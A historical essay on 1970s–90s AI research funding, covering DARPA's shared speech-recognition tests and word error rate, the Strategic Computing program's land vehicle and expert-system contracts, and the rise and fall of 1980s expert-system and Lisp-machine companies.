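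The 1976 results partly support Pierce's complaint. The comparison between Harpy and Hearsay-II was close to an experiment, since both systems were tested on the same sentences and their developers could explain much of the difference in results. Too many things varied at once for the comparison with the BBN and SDC systems to work that way.

DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s. The National Research Council dates this to 1984, when DARPA included speech in its Strategic Computing program, while Cieri and colleagues date the new speech recognition program to about 1986. Charles Wayne, the DARPA program manager, built that program around regular tests that every team took. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe that no other kind of program could have won funding in the United States at the time.

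Under this arrangement, now called the common task method, DARPA and the researchers agreed in advance on the task, the data and the scoring method. Every team developed its system using the same recordings and transcripts, then ran it on new recordings. The National Bureau of Standards (renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988) scored the output. Afterwards everyone met at a workshop to discuss the results and change the test if necessary.

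The test recordings had to be new because developers adjust a system until it does well on the recordings they have. The system can end up fitted to the peculiarities of those sentences, and only testing it on new speech will show this.

Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* describes the two collections of speech in use in 1991. For Resource Management, people read queries and commands aloud. For the Air Travel Information System, they made up their own questions about flights and spoke them to what seemed to be a computer but was partly operated by a hidden person. DARPA was paying ten groups to work on spoken language. AT&T took part in the tests without DARPA money, and Language Industry Monitor explains that managers at AT&T and IBM found the evaluations useful enough to justify joining as volunteers.

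Teams did not score their own systems, so a team that had failed could no longer report a pass. This removed the false reports that can make staged funding lose money. The shared tests also stopped each team from choosing its own grammar and speakers, which had caused so much trouble in 1976.

Many researchers disliked the change because DARPA now told them exactly what to work on and graded them repeatedly. But automatic scoring was also useful between the official tests, and some who had objected were soon measuring their own systems every hour.

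Designing a good test took several attempts. The first evaluation in DARPA's parallel work on written text, in 1987, involved six groups and twelve naval messages, ten of which the groups had already seen. It had no defined task and no scoring. At the second meeting, in 1989, the groups filled in forms with details of the events in each message, a task they had requested, and the organizers scored the answers by hand. The third round, in 1991, added interactive scoring software and irrelevant messages that the systems had to ignore. If DARPA had tied funding to the first evaluation, it would have had little basis for rewarding or punishing teams.

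### Word error rate

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate. A scoring program compares the system's transcript with a correct one made by a person, and lines up the two in the way that produces the fewest mistakes. There are three kinds. In a substitution (S), the system wrote the wrong word. In a deletion (D), it missed a word, and in an insertion (I), it added one that nobody said. If the correct transcript has N words, then:

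Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions a system makes, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show me all flights to Boston" and the system writes "show me flights to Austin now", it has deleted "all", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and inserted "now". That is three errors in six words, or 50%. A system that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

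This score requires no judgment about what the speaker meant, which makes it easy to calculate and hard to dispute. But it weights every word equally, so missing "not" in a command counts the same as missing "the", although the first error reverses the meaning. The semantic error rate of 1976 was closer to what a user cares about, but it depended on the task each team had chosen.

Comparing scores from different tests can be misleading. Hearsay-I got 45% of words wrong on average across its tasks, and four years later Harpy got 3% wrong on the document-search task. Some of that improvement was real and some came from the choice of task, but we can't tell how much came from each using the scores alone.

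Progress is easier to measure on a fixed test. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, IBM reported a word error rate of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and 5.5% in 2017. The 1995 figure is far worse than Harpy's because ordinary conversation is much harder to recognize than permitted questions read aloud. DARPA kept moving to harder material as systems improved, and in 1991 Wayne was already planning to replace Resource Management.

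The tests were one of several reasons for the progress. Interactive AI Magazine, introducing a history by Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman, credits DARPA's precise targets and common tasks, but also its strong multiyear funding, larger collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power. Harpy's developers had far less data and computing power. No comparable speech program ran in the same years with the same computers but without shared tests, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the tests.

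### How methods fell out of use

DARPA required the teams to explain what they had changed in their systems and how each change affected the score. Cieri and colleagues consider this requirement especially valuable because other teams could adopt what had worked and avoid what had not. According to the National Research Council, every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques.

An approach could therefore disappear without DARPA canceling anyone's contract. A researcher whose method kept scoring badly could learn at the next workshop how a better one worked, and switch to it while keeping the same job and grant. Researchers had much less to lose by admitting failure than a startup with one product would. By 1992 many of the speech groups were using some version of hidden Markov models, the method Baker had tried at Carnegie Mellon when it was far from the mainstream.

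The public also learned more from this than from a typical canceled program, because a low score came with a description of the system that produced it. But a low score shows only that a method did worse than others on that material, with that year's data and computers. It may not show whether the method was fundamentally wrong.

High scores also did not guarantee that a system would work on other subjects or lead to a commercial product. Madeleine Bates of BBN pointed out in 1993 that much of the work behind the best air-travel systems was painstaking manual tuning that would not carry over to another subject. In the third round of the text evaluations, groups needed an average of one person-year to adapt their systems to the test. Four years before Dragon Systems released its dictation program, Language Industry Monitor could not name a major commercial product from this work.

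### Whether regular scoring narrowed the research

By 1992, some government officials with an interest in the work were worried. That year's DARPA workshop ended with a panel at which five such officials had five minutes each to be provocative. According to Wayne's summary in *Session 14*, John Prange of the National Security Agency was concerned that so many speech groups were using variations on hidden Markov models. He thought the evaluations might be drawing too much effort toward whatever was easy to evaluate.

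Tim Anderson, who worked on speech for the Air Force, admired how well the groups cooperated but thought it unwise for most of them to "ride one wagon", and he suspected that the yearly tests kept them on the same approach. Susan Chipman of the Office of Naval Research worried about relying on brute-force statistics without good theory, and said the demonstration systems' failures had struck her more than their successes. A visitor in the audience added that frequent tests may encourage researchers to "hug the shore" when they should be trying risky, long-term work.

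The worry makes sense. A new method usually starts out worse than one that dozens of people have spent years improving. If the next test is less than a year away, a researcher who wants a good score will make a small improvement to the established method. Even if everyone acts reasonably, the field may neglect an approach that would have overtaken the others after five years.

In 1996 the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan made this argument in *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*. They thought the field should tolerate new ideas that made scores worse at first, because small improvements to existing systems might never lead to a much better design.

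Others at the 1992 workshop defended the tests. One senior researcher agreed the field needed new ideas but said putting less weight on evaluation would "surely torpedo progress". The researcher wanted DARPA to encourage innovation by choosing harder problems. A government official in the audience said anyone with an unconventional approach must still have some way to show it helps.

The official's point is hard to dispute in the long run, but it doesn't settle how long a new method should have before anyone compares it with an old one. Remko Scha, a researcher in Amsterdam who had worked at BBN, praised DARPA in 1993 for making people test their claims, then suggested leaving the groups alone for about five years to "let some new ideas crop up".

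In the early 2000s, DARPA tried a compromise with a program that aimed to cut word errors in conversational speech to a fifth of their existing level within five years. According to Speech Technology Magazine's *Whats New in Government sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, one part of the program funded approaches radically different from existing methods. This let DARPA keep the shared test for most of the work while giving some researchers a reason to try something else.

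The history of neural networks supports both sides. Bourlard and Morgan, among others, combined them with hidden Markov models in the late 1980s and 1990s, but for years few researchers worked on the combination. Around 2010, researchers trained much larger networks on far more data and got substantially lower error rates on the established tests, including Switchboard. Most of the field switched within a few years. The tests helped researchers recognize the better method quickly once it was ready, but may also have kept many of them from working on it earlier. Since the successful versions needed computing power that wasn't available in the 1990s, any delay the tests caused was probably shorter than the fifteen or twenty years between the early work and the later results.

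Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) extends this criticism to AI as a whole. It traces the field's concentration on ever larger neural networks to the government's shift toward benchmarks in the late 1980s. Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks gave researchers clear signs of progress and made it easy for newcomers to join, but they object that benchmarks discouraged work that did not promise a better score, including work on making models easier to explain. This fits what Prange saw in speech recognition, but it is hard to isolate benchmarks as the cause. Companies also invested in large neural networks because they were useful, and would have had reason to do so without public rankings.

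Kenneth Church helped bring data-driven methods back into language research in the 1990s. He and Hestness fear that the research literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard", in which publication depends on a score and authors no longer need to explain why a method works. Wayne's teams had to give that explanation to their competitors at every workshop. If a field ranks results without requiring explanations, a researcher with a poor score has little reason to publish, and others may repeat the same failure.

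## The Strategic Computing program, 1983 to 1993

The new speech research belonged to a much larger DARPA program called Strategic Computing, which aimed to build machines that could see, reason and understand language. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) put the program's total cost between 1983 and 1993 at just over $1 billion. The speech teams took the same tests, while most other teams had to satisfy a program manager or perform at a scheduled demonstration.

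Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the program. He wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together, as a "technology base", and then see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted he could sell that to Congress. According to the Good Science Project, Cooper wanted specific military applications with target dates, partly to win the money and partly to steer the research. Kahn thought nobody could predict research that well, but he gave way. Japan had recently announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and Congress's alarm at this helped both men.

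The plan of October 1983 combined their ideas. It included a pyramid, with chips and shared equipment near the bottom, AI near the top and military applications at the peak, and a timeline with dated milestones. There were three applications:

- the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would drive itself on reconnaissance for the army
- the Pilot's Associate, which would advise air force pilots on threats, tactics and the state of their aircraft
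- Battle Management, which would help naval commanders assess threats and plan operations

All three depended on technology that did not exist yet. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle would need a computer that could carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times as many as 1983 machines could. The computer also had to fit in 6 to 15 cubic feet. The Pilot's Associate needed to understand speech in a noisy cockpit.

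Cooper could not wait for the technology base before starting on the applications, because he had used them to sell the program. Contracting delays reversed the intended order in the vehicle program. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, got its contract in August 1984, but some of the researchers supposed to supply it with better vision software did not get theirs until 1986.

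### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clint Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge of the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what it could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and added about 20%. They objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers too hard.

Martin Marietta's contract paid $10.6 million over 42 months, with an optional $6 million for two more years. The first demonstration was due in November 1985, but DARPA then added an earlier one, in May, which Roland and Shiman suggest may have been timed for congressional budget hearings. Martin had so little time that it bought most of the parts ready-made. The vehicle was a white box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with a video camera at the front.

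The vehicle followed a road in four steps:

1. The vision software found the edges of the road in the camera's image.
2. It calculated a line of points down the middle of the road and placed them on a three-dimensional map.
3. A second program compared these points with the previous set. If they looked plausible, it used them to plot a path.
4. A third program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and corrected the steering and speed.

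In the first demonstration, the second program could replace an implausible set of points with a guess based on stored data, so the vehicle could in effect drive blind for up to a quarter of the course. The later demonstrations did not allow this.

| Demonstration | What the vehicle had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about a kilometer of mostly straight road, using vision for at least 75% of it | Covered 1,016 meters at about 3.5 km/h, using vision for 86% |
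| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn around and return | Passed, with some erratic behavior |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

Another demonstration, in June 1986, went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press. But Martin's engineers had discovered that following a road was much harder than anyone had expected. The vision software worked differently from day to day as the light changed. Shadows, fresh asphalt, and dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the road all confused it. When the engineers let the camera turn to follow curves, the camera and the steering both reacted to the same bend, and the vehicle swerved from side to side until it left the road.

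The University of Maryland, which supplied the early vision software, never found one method that worked on every road. Its "flat-earth" method ran quickly but assumed the ground was level. A second handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Martin always had a public demonstration a few months away, so it used whatever would work on the test track. It chose the flat-earth method for a time, and a subcontractor wrote obstacle-avoidance software so specialized that it could not even be tested in a parking lot. After the first demonstration, the engineers concluded that they had spent too much time on work that did not help them pass. Their caution made sense, because Kelly had invited reporters to watch the vehicle and a public failure could have hurt the whole program.

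DARPA had also intended university researchers to try out risky ideas on the vehicle, but Martin rarely had time for this. In the two months before one demonstration, it ran the vehicle more than 400 times. Martin's computers were not on the research network and did not use the universities' usual operating system, so outsiders could not easily send it their software. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon, feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

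Carnegie Mellon therefore asked for its own vehicle. DARPA paid for Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with room for researchers and their computers. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters a second, which was far too slow to impress reporters. But its builders could test ideas that might fail, and from 1986 they passed some of their software to Martin.

On November 6, 1987, the day after Martin's most successful demonstration, DARPA officials and outside researchers met at the test site to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". He argued that the demonstration requirements had little to do with the state of the research, and that Martin spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques. On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and ended development. It kept the vehicle as a test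 bed for other researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. DARPA canceled the test bed in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

Martin had passed its demonstrations, so the milestones gave DARPA no reason to stop. They measured speed on a familiar road, and a vehicle could get faster there without driving much better elsewhere. It took a panel of people who understood the software to point this out. The panel was not neutral, though, because Kanade helped lead the research on Navlab, which competed with Martin's vehicle for money and attention.

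DARPA also had reasons unrelated to the technology. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer, who misunderstood the project's purpose, complained that a huge, slow, white machine would be an easy target. The decision therefore counts only partly as early termination. There was also little public explanation of it, and Roland and Shiman had to get Kanade's written review from Kanade himself.

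### Two contracts for a general expert system

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. In the early 1980s, expert systems usually had two parts. A knowledge base held facts and rules that programmers had collected by interviewing specialists, often in the form "if these things are true, conclude this". An inference engine applied the rules to a new case, and each conclusion could cause other rules to apply, until the system reached an answer.

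Companies were building these systems separately for each customer. DARPA wanted a ready-made, general-purpose version that a programmer could fill with knowledge about any subject. All three military applications were supposed to use it.

The 1983 plan called for systems that had 30,000 rules and fired 12,000 a second. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second, so DARPA wanted fifteen times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed. Faster computers could supply much of the speed, but people still had to write the rules. The developers of MYCIN, a 1970s medical system, had taken 20 person-years to write 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years, though they would take only 12 person-years at the pace of GASOIL, a 1986 system. Because the effort per rule varied about a hundredfold, the number of rules was a poor measure of how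 much expertise a system contained.

DARPA asked for proposals in February 1984 and received fifty. Ronald Ohlander, the program manager, chose a California startup called Teknowledge to build the general tool. Lynn Conway, a senior DARPA official, insisted on a second contractor, so he added IntelliCorp, another startup a few miles away. DARPA initially budgeted about $1.8 million for Teknowledge and $1.3 million for IntelliCorp. (Both also had private investors.)

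Using two contractors gave DARPA some protection if one company performed badly, but much less if the idea itself was wrong. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading advocate of expert systems, had helped found both companies, and both were extending the same kind of software. IntelliCorp promised a tool that could plan, consider hypothetical situations, explain its conclusions and find shortcuts. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them in one program.

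Allen Sears, a navy officer with a doctorate, took over the contracts from Ohlander. He seldom visited the companies. About every six months, he gathered all his project leaders, often at a resort, to present their progress to one another. They prepared carefully because nobody wanted to look foolish in front of colleagues, but they also tacitly agreed not to embarrass each other in front of Sears. According to Roland and Shiman, a manager in his position learned less from what people said than from how nervous they looked and how the audience reacted.

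Speech researchers at their workshops also knew one another well, but they had scores from a neutral party. Sears had no such scores when he asked in October 1986 for another $5.4 million to continue Teknowledge's work for two years. DARPA renewed IntelliCorp's contract as well, though neither company had made a breakthrough. By then Saul Amarel, who ran the computing office, doubted that a general-purpose system was the right goal.

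### Schwartz's decision

Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, succeeded Amarel in the fall of 1987. He thought DARPA had too little money to force a technology into existence and should look for fields that were already advancing. He did not think AI was one of them, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would fail no matter how hard anyone beat the rowers.

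Schwartz had argued that year, in an essay for the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI had found no general principles by which a machine could organize its own knowledge. In his view, expert systems worked because clever programmers had narrowed the problem and written specialized software for it. If he was right, a general-purpose expert system was close to a contradiction, and better management would not help.

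On his first trip to the West Coast, Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and called in the project leaders one at a time. Each stood at the far end and had fifteen minutes or less to justify the funding. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, thought it was "Kafkaesque" and was sure that Schwartz had come to kill the programs. Schwartz let the two contracts continue, but he told the companies that they would get less money than they had expected and no further support after the contracts ended. They had to deliver whatever they could by the end of fiscal 1990.

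This was about four years into the program. Schwartz had made his general argument public, but apparently not his assessment of the two projects. Roland and Shiman reconstruct the hotel meetings from interviews with Fikes and with Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, and cite no published evaluation of either contract. Fikes and Hayes-Roth had both lost funding, so they had reason to remember the process as unfair. Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

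A fifteen-minute interview is weak evidence for ending a project, especially when the interviewer has already published his conclusion. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed Schwartz figures for three years of progress in speech, driving and language, and he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas". He made cuts, but he increased funding for speech research, which was developing standard tests, and for Navlab, partly because of Kanade's reputation. He also started small programs in machine learning and neural networks.

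Schwartz also had budgetary reasons to cut AI. He wanted to spend more on parallel computers, which use many processors at once, and his superiors were pressing him for deeper cuts. Between 1987 and 1989 his office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million.

Teknowledge delivered its tool, ABE, late and without much of what the company had promised. The navy used ABE to prototype a system for comparing campaign strategies, and engineers used it to model and assemble the Pilot's Associate. ABE did not sell. It was written in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, while General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted its software in the more common C. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating ABE into C.

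IntelliCorp built a prototype with many of the planned features, including the ability to consider hypothetical situations and explain its conclusions. It added some of these features to its existing product. After Fikes left in October 1987 to look for more stable funding, the remaining researchers worked on their own parts of the system, and nobody made the parts work together. Roland and Shiman give no measured speed for either company's tool to compare with the target of 12,000 rules a second.

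Schwartz's decision may have contributed to this outcome, since people tend to leave a team that expects to lose its funding. Even so, he was probably right about the approach. Gwern points out that the fast computers did eventually arrive, but that expert systems could not make use of them. Feigenbaum later conceded that the first generation of expert systems had been narrow and brittle.

The most useful public account of the failure came from Hayes-Roth. In 1987 he wrote that the program was aiming for 10,000 rules or more, already a third of the original figure. When he revised the article in 1992, he gave no target for speed and explained that researchers still lacked a theory for enlarging these systems while keeping their behavior understandable. In 1994 he and Neil Jacobstein wrote that the existing technology "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".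 By then his research division had closed and he had returned to consulting, so he had much less to lose by saying so than in 1986, when his contract was up for renewal.

### How the program disappeared

DARPA never published a comparable account of the program as a whole. It stopped issuing annual reports after 1988. The next report became a plan for a second phase, and DARPA did not release it. The plan listed machine intelligence under "software" instead of giving it its own level in the pyramid, as the earlier plan had. DARPA's director, Craig Fields, did not mention Strategic Computing by name when he testified to Congress about the budget in March 1990.

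Meanwhile, several federal agencies were preparing a joint program in high-performance computing. DARPA moved its work on parallel computers into that program, and the goal changed from machine intelligence to large scientific calculations. Strategic Computing formally ended on June 30, 1993. Roland and Shiman write that congressional auditors noticed the switch that year, but Congress did not ask for an explanation. DARPA had defensible reasons for changing the goal of a billion-dollar program, but it never had to say that the original goal was out of reach.

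The official verdict on the Pilot's Associate also lacked candor. In March 1988 Lockheed's version handled a simulated flight well, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The Good Science Project says this was not behind schedule, because the developers expected faster machines, and that the air force then chose to prepare the system for real aircraft. Roland and Shiman, drawing on Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, say that DARPA ordered the change and that it shocked the people involved. The developers had to stop experimenting and build something they could install soon. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza and other insiders considered the program a failure, and by the end of the decade no such system was in operational use.

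Official documents are therefore a poor guide to what happened. At a meeting of the history project's advisory board, the people who had run the program dismissed a document that Roland and Shiman had cited, because DARPA had written it to suit Congress. They then admitted that they knew of no document the historians could take at face value.

The admission should also be treated with some caution. The historians point out that the participants had a motive to make it, because if no document can be trusted, everyone has to rely on the participants' memories. The remark also concerned the agency's own paperwork. Researchers were more candid in their technical papers, and in 1991 those at Carnegie Mellon were still reporting that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

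Some of the evidence disappeared through neglect, though the historians saw no sign of a cover-up. When DARPA moved offices in the early 1990s, the computing staff ignored repeated reminders to pack their files, and most of a roomful of boxes was lost. The historians found better documents in former employees' garages and attics than they got from DARPA.

DARPA commissioned the history in 1992 and paid for most of the research. Howard Frank, a later head of the computing office, concluded that the agency could not benefit from sponsoring it, because a favorable book would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. He withdrew support, restored it and then withdrew it again. The lead author ended the contract early, and the book came out nine years after the program closed. After the speech program of the 1970s, by contrast, DARPA had paid for a study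 of what had failed and published it within four years.

### What DARPA got for its money

The program's defenders have a good case that the money was well spent. Speech and language research met or exceeded their 1983 goals. Navy staff at Pearl Harbor tested successive versions of a Battle Management system on live data about the Pacific fleet. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes planning that usually took the staff 15 hours. The navy had wanted such a system and helped to specify it, which the army never did for the land vehicle. Planning was also an easier problem for expert systems than driving was for computer vision.

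Parallel computing was probably the program's largest success. Computers with many processors had been mostly experimental. DARPA funded several competing designs, bought early machines for researchers and spent more on designs as they showed results. In late 1996 Intel and Sandia National Laboratories built a machine that performed more than a trillion calculations a second, a goal DARPA's managers had pursued since the late 1980s. DARPA shares the credit with other agencies and with industry. One of its favorite companies, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and the new computers were hard to program. But Gwern notes that many of the parallel designs in use today date from this period and that DARPA funded much of the early work.

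The boldest claim concerns DART, software that helped the US military plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during Strategic Computing. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, went further, saying it had repaid thirty years of AI investment within months, according to an article that Gwern quotes. Reis had an obvious interest in saying so. As Gwern adds, the saving may mainly show how expensive a war is, or how inefficient military logistics had been. DART was not one of the applications in the 1983 plan, so a reviewer who checked only the original milestones would have missed it.

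Budget cuts make the failures harder to judge. The original plan called for $150 million a year from 1986, but the program had only about $104 million that year and peaked at $132 million in 1988. Some insiders blamed the cuts for the program's shortcomings. The cuts did delay the parallel computers that the applications needed. They explain less of the failure of the general expert system, which lacked a workable method more than computing power.

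Work on self-driving vehicles survived the end of Martin's contract because DARPA kept funding Carnegie Mellon. In the 1990s a later Navlab used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely ignored, to drive at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway. Gwern considers the vehicles of the 1980s direct ancestors of DARPA's contests in the 2000s. If so, canceling Martin's vehicle did the field little lasting harm, but only because DARPA had paid for a second team that did not have to perform for the press.

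## Expert-system and Lisp-machine companies on venture money

While Teknowledge and IntelliCorp worked on a general expert system for DARPA, they also sold simpler tools to businesses and shares to the public. A DARPA program manager could at least ask to see the software, but most shareholders had to judge the companies by their sales, contracts and demonstrations, which looked very good in the mid-1980s.

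Phillips's 1999 MIT master's thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, follows about a dozen venture-funded expert-system and Lisp-machine companies, using interviews, press reports and a 1994 book by the industry journalist Harvey Newquist. The best known of these companies, Symbolics, made computers designed for AI programs.

### Shells and Lisp machines

The software companies mostly sold expert-system "shells". A shell had an inference engine but an empty knowledge base, so the customer had to interview its own specialists and write the rules. IntelliCorp's shell, KEE, cost $60,000.

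Developers wrote most of the early shells in Lisp, a programming language McCarthy invented in the late 1950s. Lisp stores everything as lists, including the program itself, so one Lisp program can examine or rewrite another. Its lists can also grow while the program runs. Researchers liked this flexibility, but Lisp programs used a lot of memory and ran slowly on ordinary computers.

*Symbolics, Inc*, a case study by MIT students Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes two problems with the PDP-10, a common laboratory computer of the 1970s. The machine stored each link in a list as two 18-bit addresses. An 18-bit address can distinguish only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, memory locations, which was too few for a large expert system. The PDP-10 also responded slowly because many people shared each machine.

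In 1974 Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt began building a computer at MIT for one Lisp programmer to use at a time. Their Lisp machine had a larger memory space and instructions for the most common Lisp operations. Four of the 32 bits in each word recorded what kind of data the other 28 held, which helped the machine catch errors as a program ran. In Knight's comparison, one short program took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the new machine.

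Other laboratories wanted these machines, and MIT did not want to manufacture them. In 1980 the people around the project split into two companies. Greenblatt's company, Lisp Machines Inc., was supposed to grow from its own sales. Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* gives the view from Symbolics, the other company, that a computer manufacturer needed outside capital. Lisp Machines Inc. eventually took about $40 million from investors anyway and filed for bankruptcy in 1987.

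Investors had several reasons to be interested. Digital Equipment Corporation was using an expert system called XCON to configure its computers. Feigenbaum had co-written a popular book warning that Japan might take the lead in AI. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's Strategic Computing program also attracted a great deal of venture capital to the field. *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), by the market research firm INPUT, has a section headed "AI Market Exploding". Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million, though she warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year.

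### Three companies

The figures below come from Phillips, except for Symbolics' revenue, which comes from Graylin and colleagues.

| | Symbolics | Teknowledge | IntelliCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1980 | 1981 | 1980 |
| Main products | Lisp machines | Shells and consulting | The KEE shell and training |
| Money raised | Over $70 million | About $17 million before going public | About $32 million in two share offerings |
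| Went public | November 1984 | March 1986 | December 1983 |
| Customers | AI laboratories, defense contractors, large companies | Large companies, DARPA | Large companies, DARPA |
| Highest yearly revenue reported | $114 million (1986) | $14 million (1988) | $22 million (1989) |
| What happened | Bankruptcy in 1993 | Merger around the end of 1988 | Moved into other business software |

Symbolics fell fastest, with product revenue dropping from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million two years later. Service revenue doubled to $25.5 million over the same period, but this offset little more than a quarter of the decline. The chairman wanted to design new high-end machines, while the president wanted to cut costs and sell the software separately. Both had left by early 1988. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Symbolics' *Form 8-K* (1996) records that a court dismissed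 the case in May 1996.

Teknowledge sold stakes to General Motors, Procter & Gamble and other large companies before it went public. Its shares started at $13, or 81 times yearly earnings. At that price, profits would have had to quadruple to bring the ratio down to 20. Two years later the company lost $10 million. Cheaper products were part of the trouble, since by 1988 a simple expert-system shell sold for $99. Teknowledge merged with a company that sold computer systems to manufacturers, and the combined business kept losing money until about 1994.

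IntelliCorp began as IntelliGenetics, which sold software to genetic researchers, and was the first company to go public as an AI business. It had not made a profit when it sold another $22.7 million of shares in late 1985. In 1989 it earned almost $1 million, but that was its last profitable year in the period Phillips covers. It then bought another company's programming tool and began to move away from its own, KEE. This confused customers, and they stopped buying. A deal to sell the whole company for $34 million collapsed in November 1991.

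### What investors could and could not see

Sales did not show whether customers had built anything useful with the shells and machines they bought, because a machine that sat idle added as much to that year's revenue as one that ran every day. Phillips writes that excitement about AI led many companies to buy Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them, and that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into regular use.

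Sometimes the sale itself was doubtful. According to Phillips, Symbolics shipped a new model before it worked so that it could record the revenue, and repaired the machines afterward. This seems to have been in 1984, the year the company went public.

Revenue from corporate customers was also less independent than it looked, because some of the customers were shareholders. In 1985 Ford committed about $14 million to Inference, another maker of shells, in a package of shares and software development contracts. Some of that money would therefore have been recorded as Inference's sales. Carnegie Group, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon, earned 90% of its 1986 revenue from custom projects, many of them for companies that owned part of it.

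A small expert system can work well in a demonstration when someone who knows its limits chooses the questions. But investors needed to know whether a customer could keep thousands of rules accurate and consistent as its business changed. They could learn this only by watching a large system for several years, and few companies had one to show.

One figure in the accounts did suggest that customers could not fill the shells themselves. If they could have, the vendors would have earned most of their money from software, but in the second half of 1985 Teknowledge got only a quarter of its sales from software and half from services. The *Wall Street Journal* article that Phillips cites for this appeared in March 1986, the month the company went public. IntelliCorp's own engineers built most of the successful KEE systems or worked closely with the customers who did.

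Venture investors treated the consulting as a business problem. A software company can sell another copy at almost no cost, while a consulting firm has to hire more people to grow. So investors pressed the companies to develop more products. Phillips partly agrees, because she thinks inexperienced managers misjudged how much help customers would need. But the amount of consulting was also evidence that the general-purpose tools did not work very well without their makers' help.

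### How much of the demand was government money

Chuck Williams, a founder of Inference, told Phillips that government sponsorship had created an artificial market for expert-system tools, and that this explained the early success of all four leading companies: Inference, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Carnegie Group. Inference had trouble getting DARPA contracts, so Williams may have had some reason to play down his rivals' success, but he admitted that his own company had benefited too.

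Investors would have found the government's share of Symbolics' sales hard to measure. Graylin and colleagues report that money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program nicknamed "Star Wars", reached Symbolics through its customers. The government paid a contractor to develop an expert system, the contractor bought Lisp machines for the work, and Symbolics recorded a sale to a private company.

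Graylin and colleagues do not say what share of sales came from such contracts, but the totals suggest it could have been large. The National Research Council puts federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, at $157 million in 1985 and $252 million in 1986. Phillips puts expert-system sales at $74 million in 1985 and the Lisp-machine market at about $200 million in 1986. If researchers had spent a fifth of the 1986 federal money on Lisp machines, their purchases would have made up about a quarter of that market.

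Government customers wanted complex Lisp programs and did not insist that the results pay for themselves. Manufacturers and banks would eventually ask whether an expert system saved money, so sales to defense researchers were a poor guide to how many businesses would buy one.

Cuts in government spending, which Phillips and several people she interviewed blame for much of the collapse, probably don't fully explain Symbolics' decline. Total federal spending on AI research rose to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council, while Symbolics' product revenue was falling by 45%. That total may not include all missile-defense contracts, though, and DARPA did cut some of its AI budget.

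### The warnings

Investors had public warnings. At an MIT meeting on the AI business in 1983, the venture capitalist Frederick Adler called the field "faddish" and questioned what needs it would meet. IntelliCorp raised $9 million from the public that December.

McCarthy (1984) made the main technical criticism of expert systems in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually did not detect when they had reached their limits.

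His example was MYCIN, the medical system whose empty version had inspired the commercial shells. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but no concept of illness or death. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the untreated diarrhea first. MYCIN also had no information about Legionnaires' disease, which researchers understood only after the system was finished.

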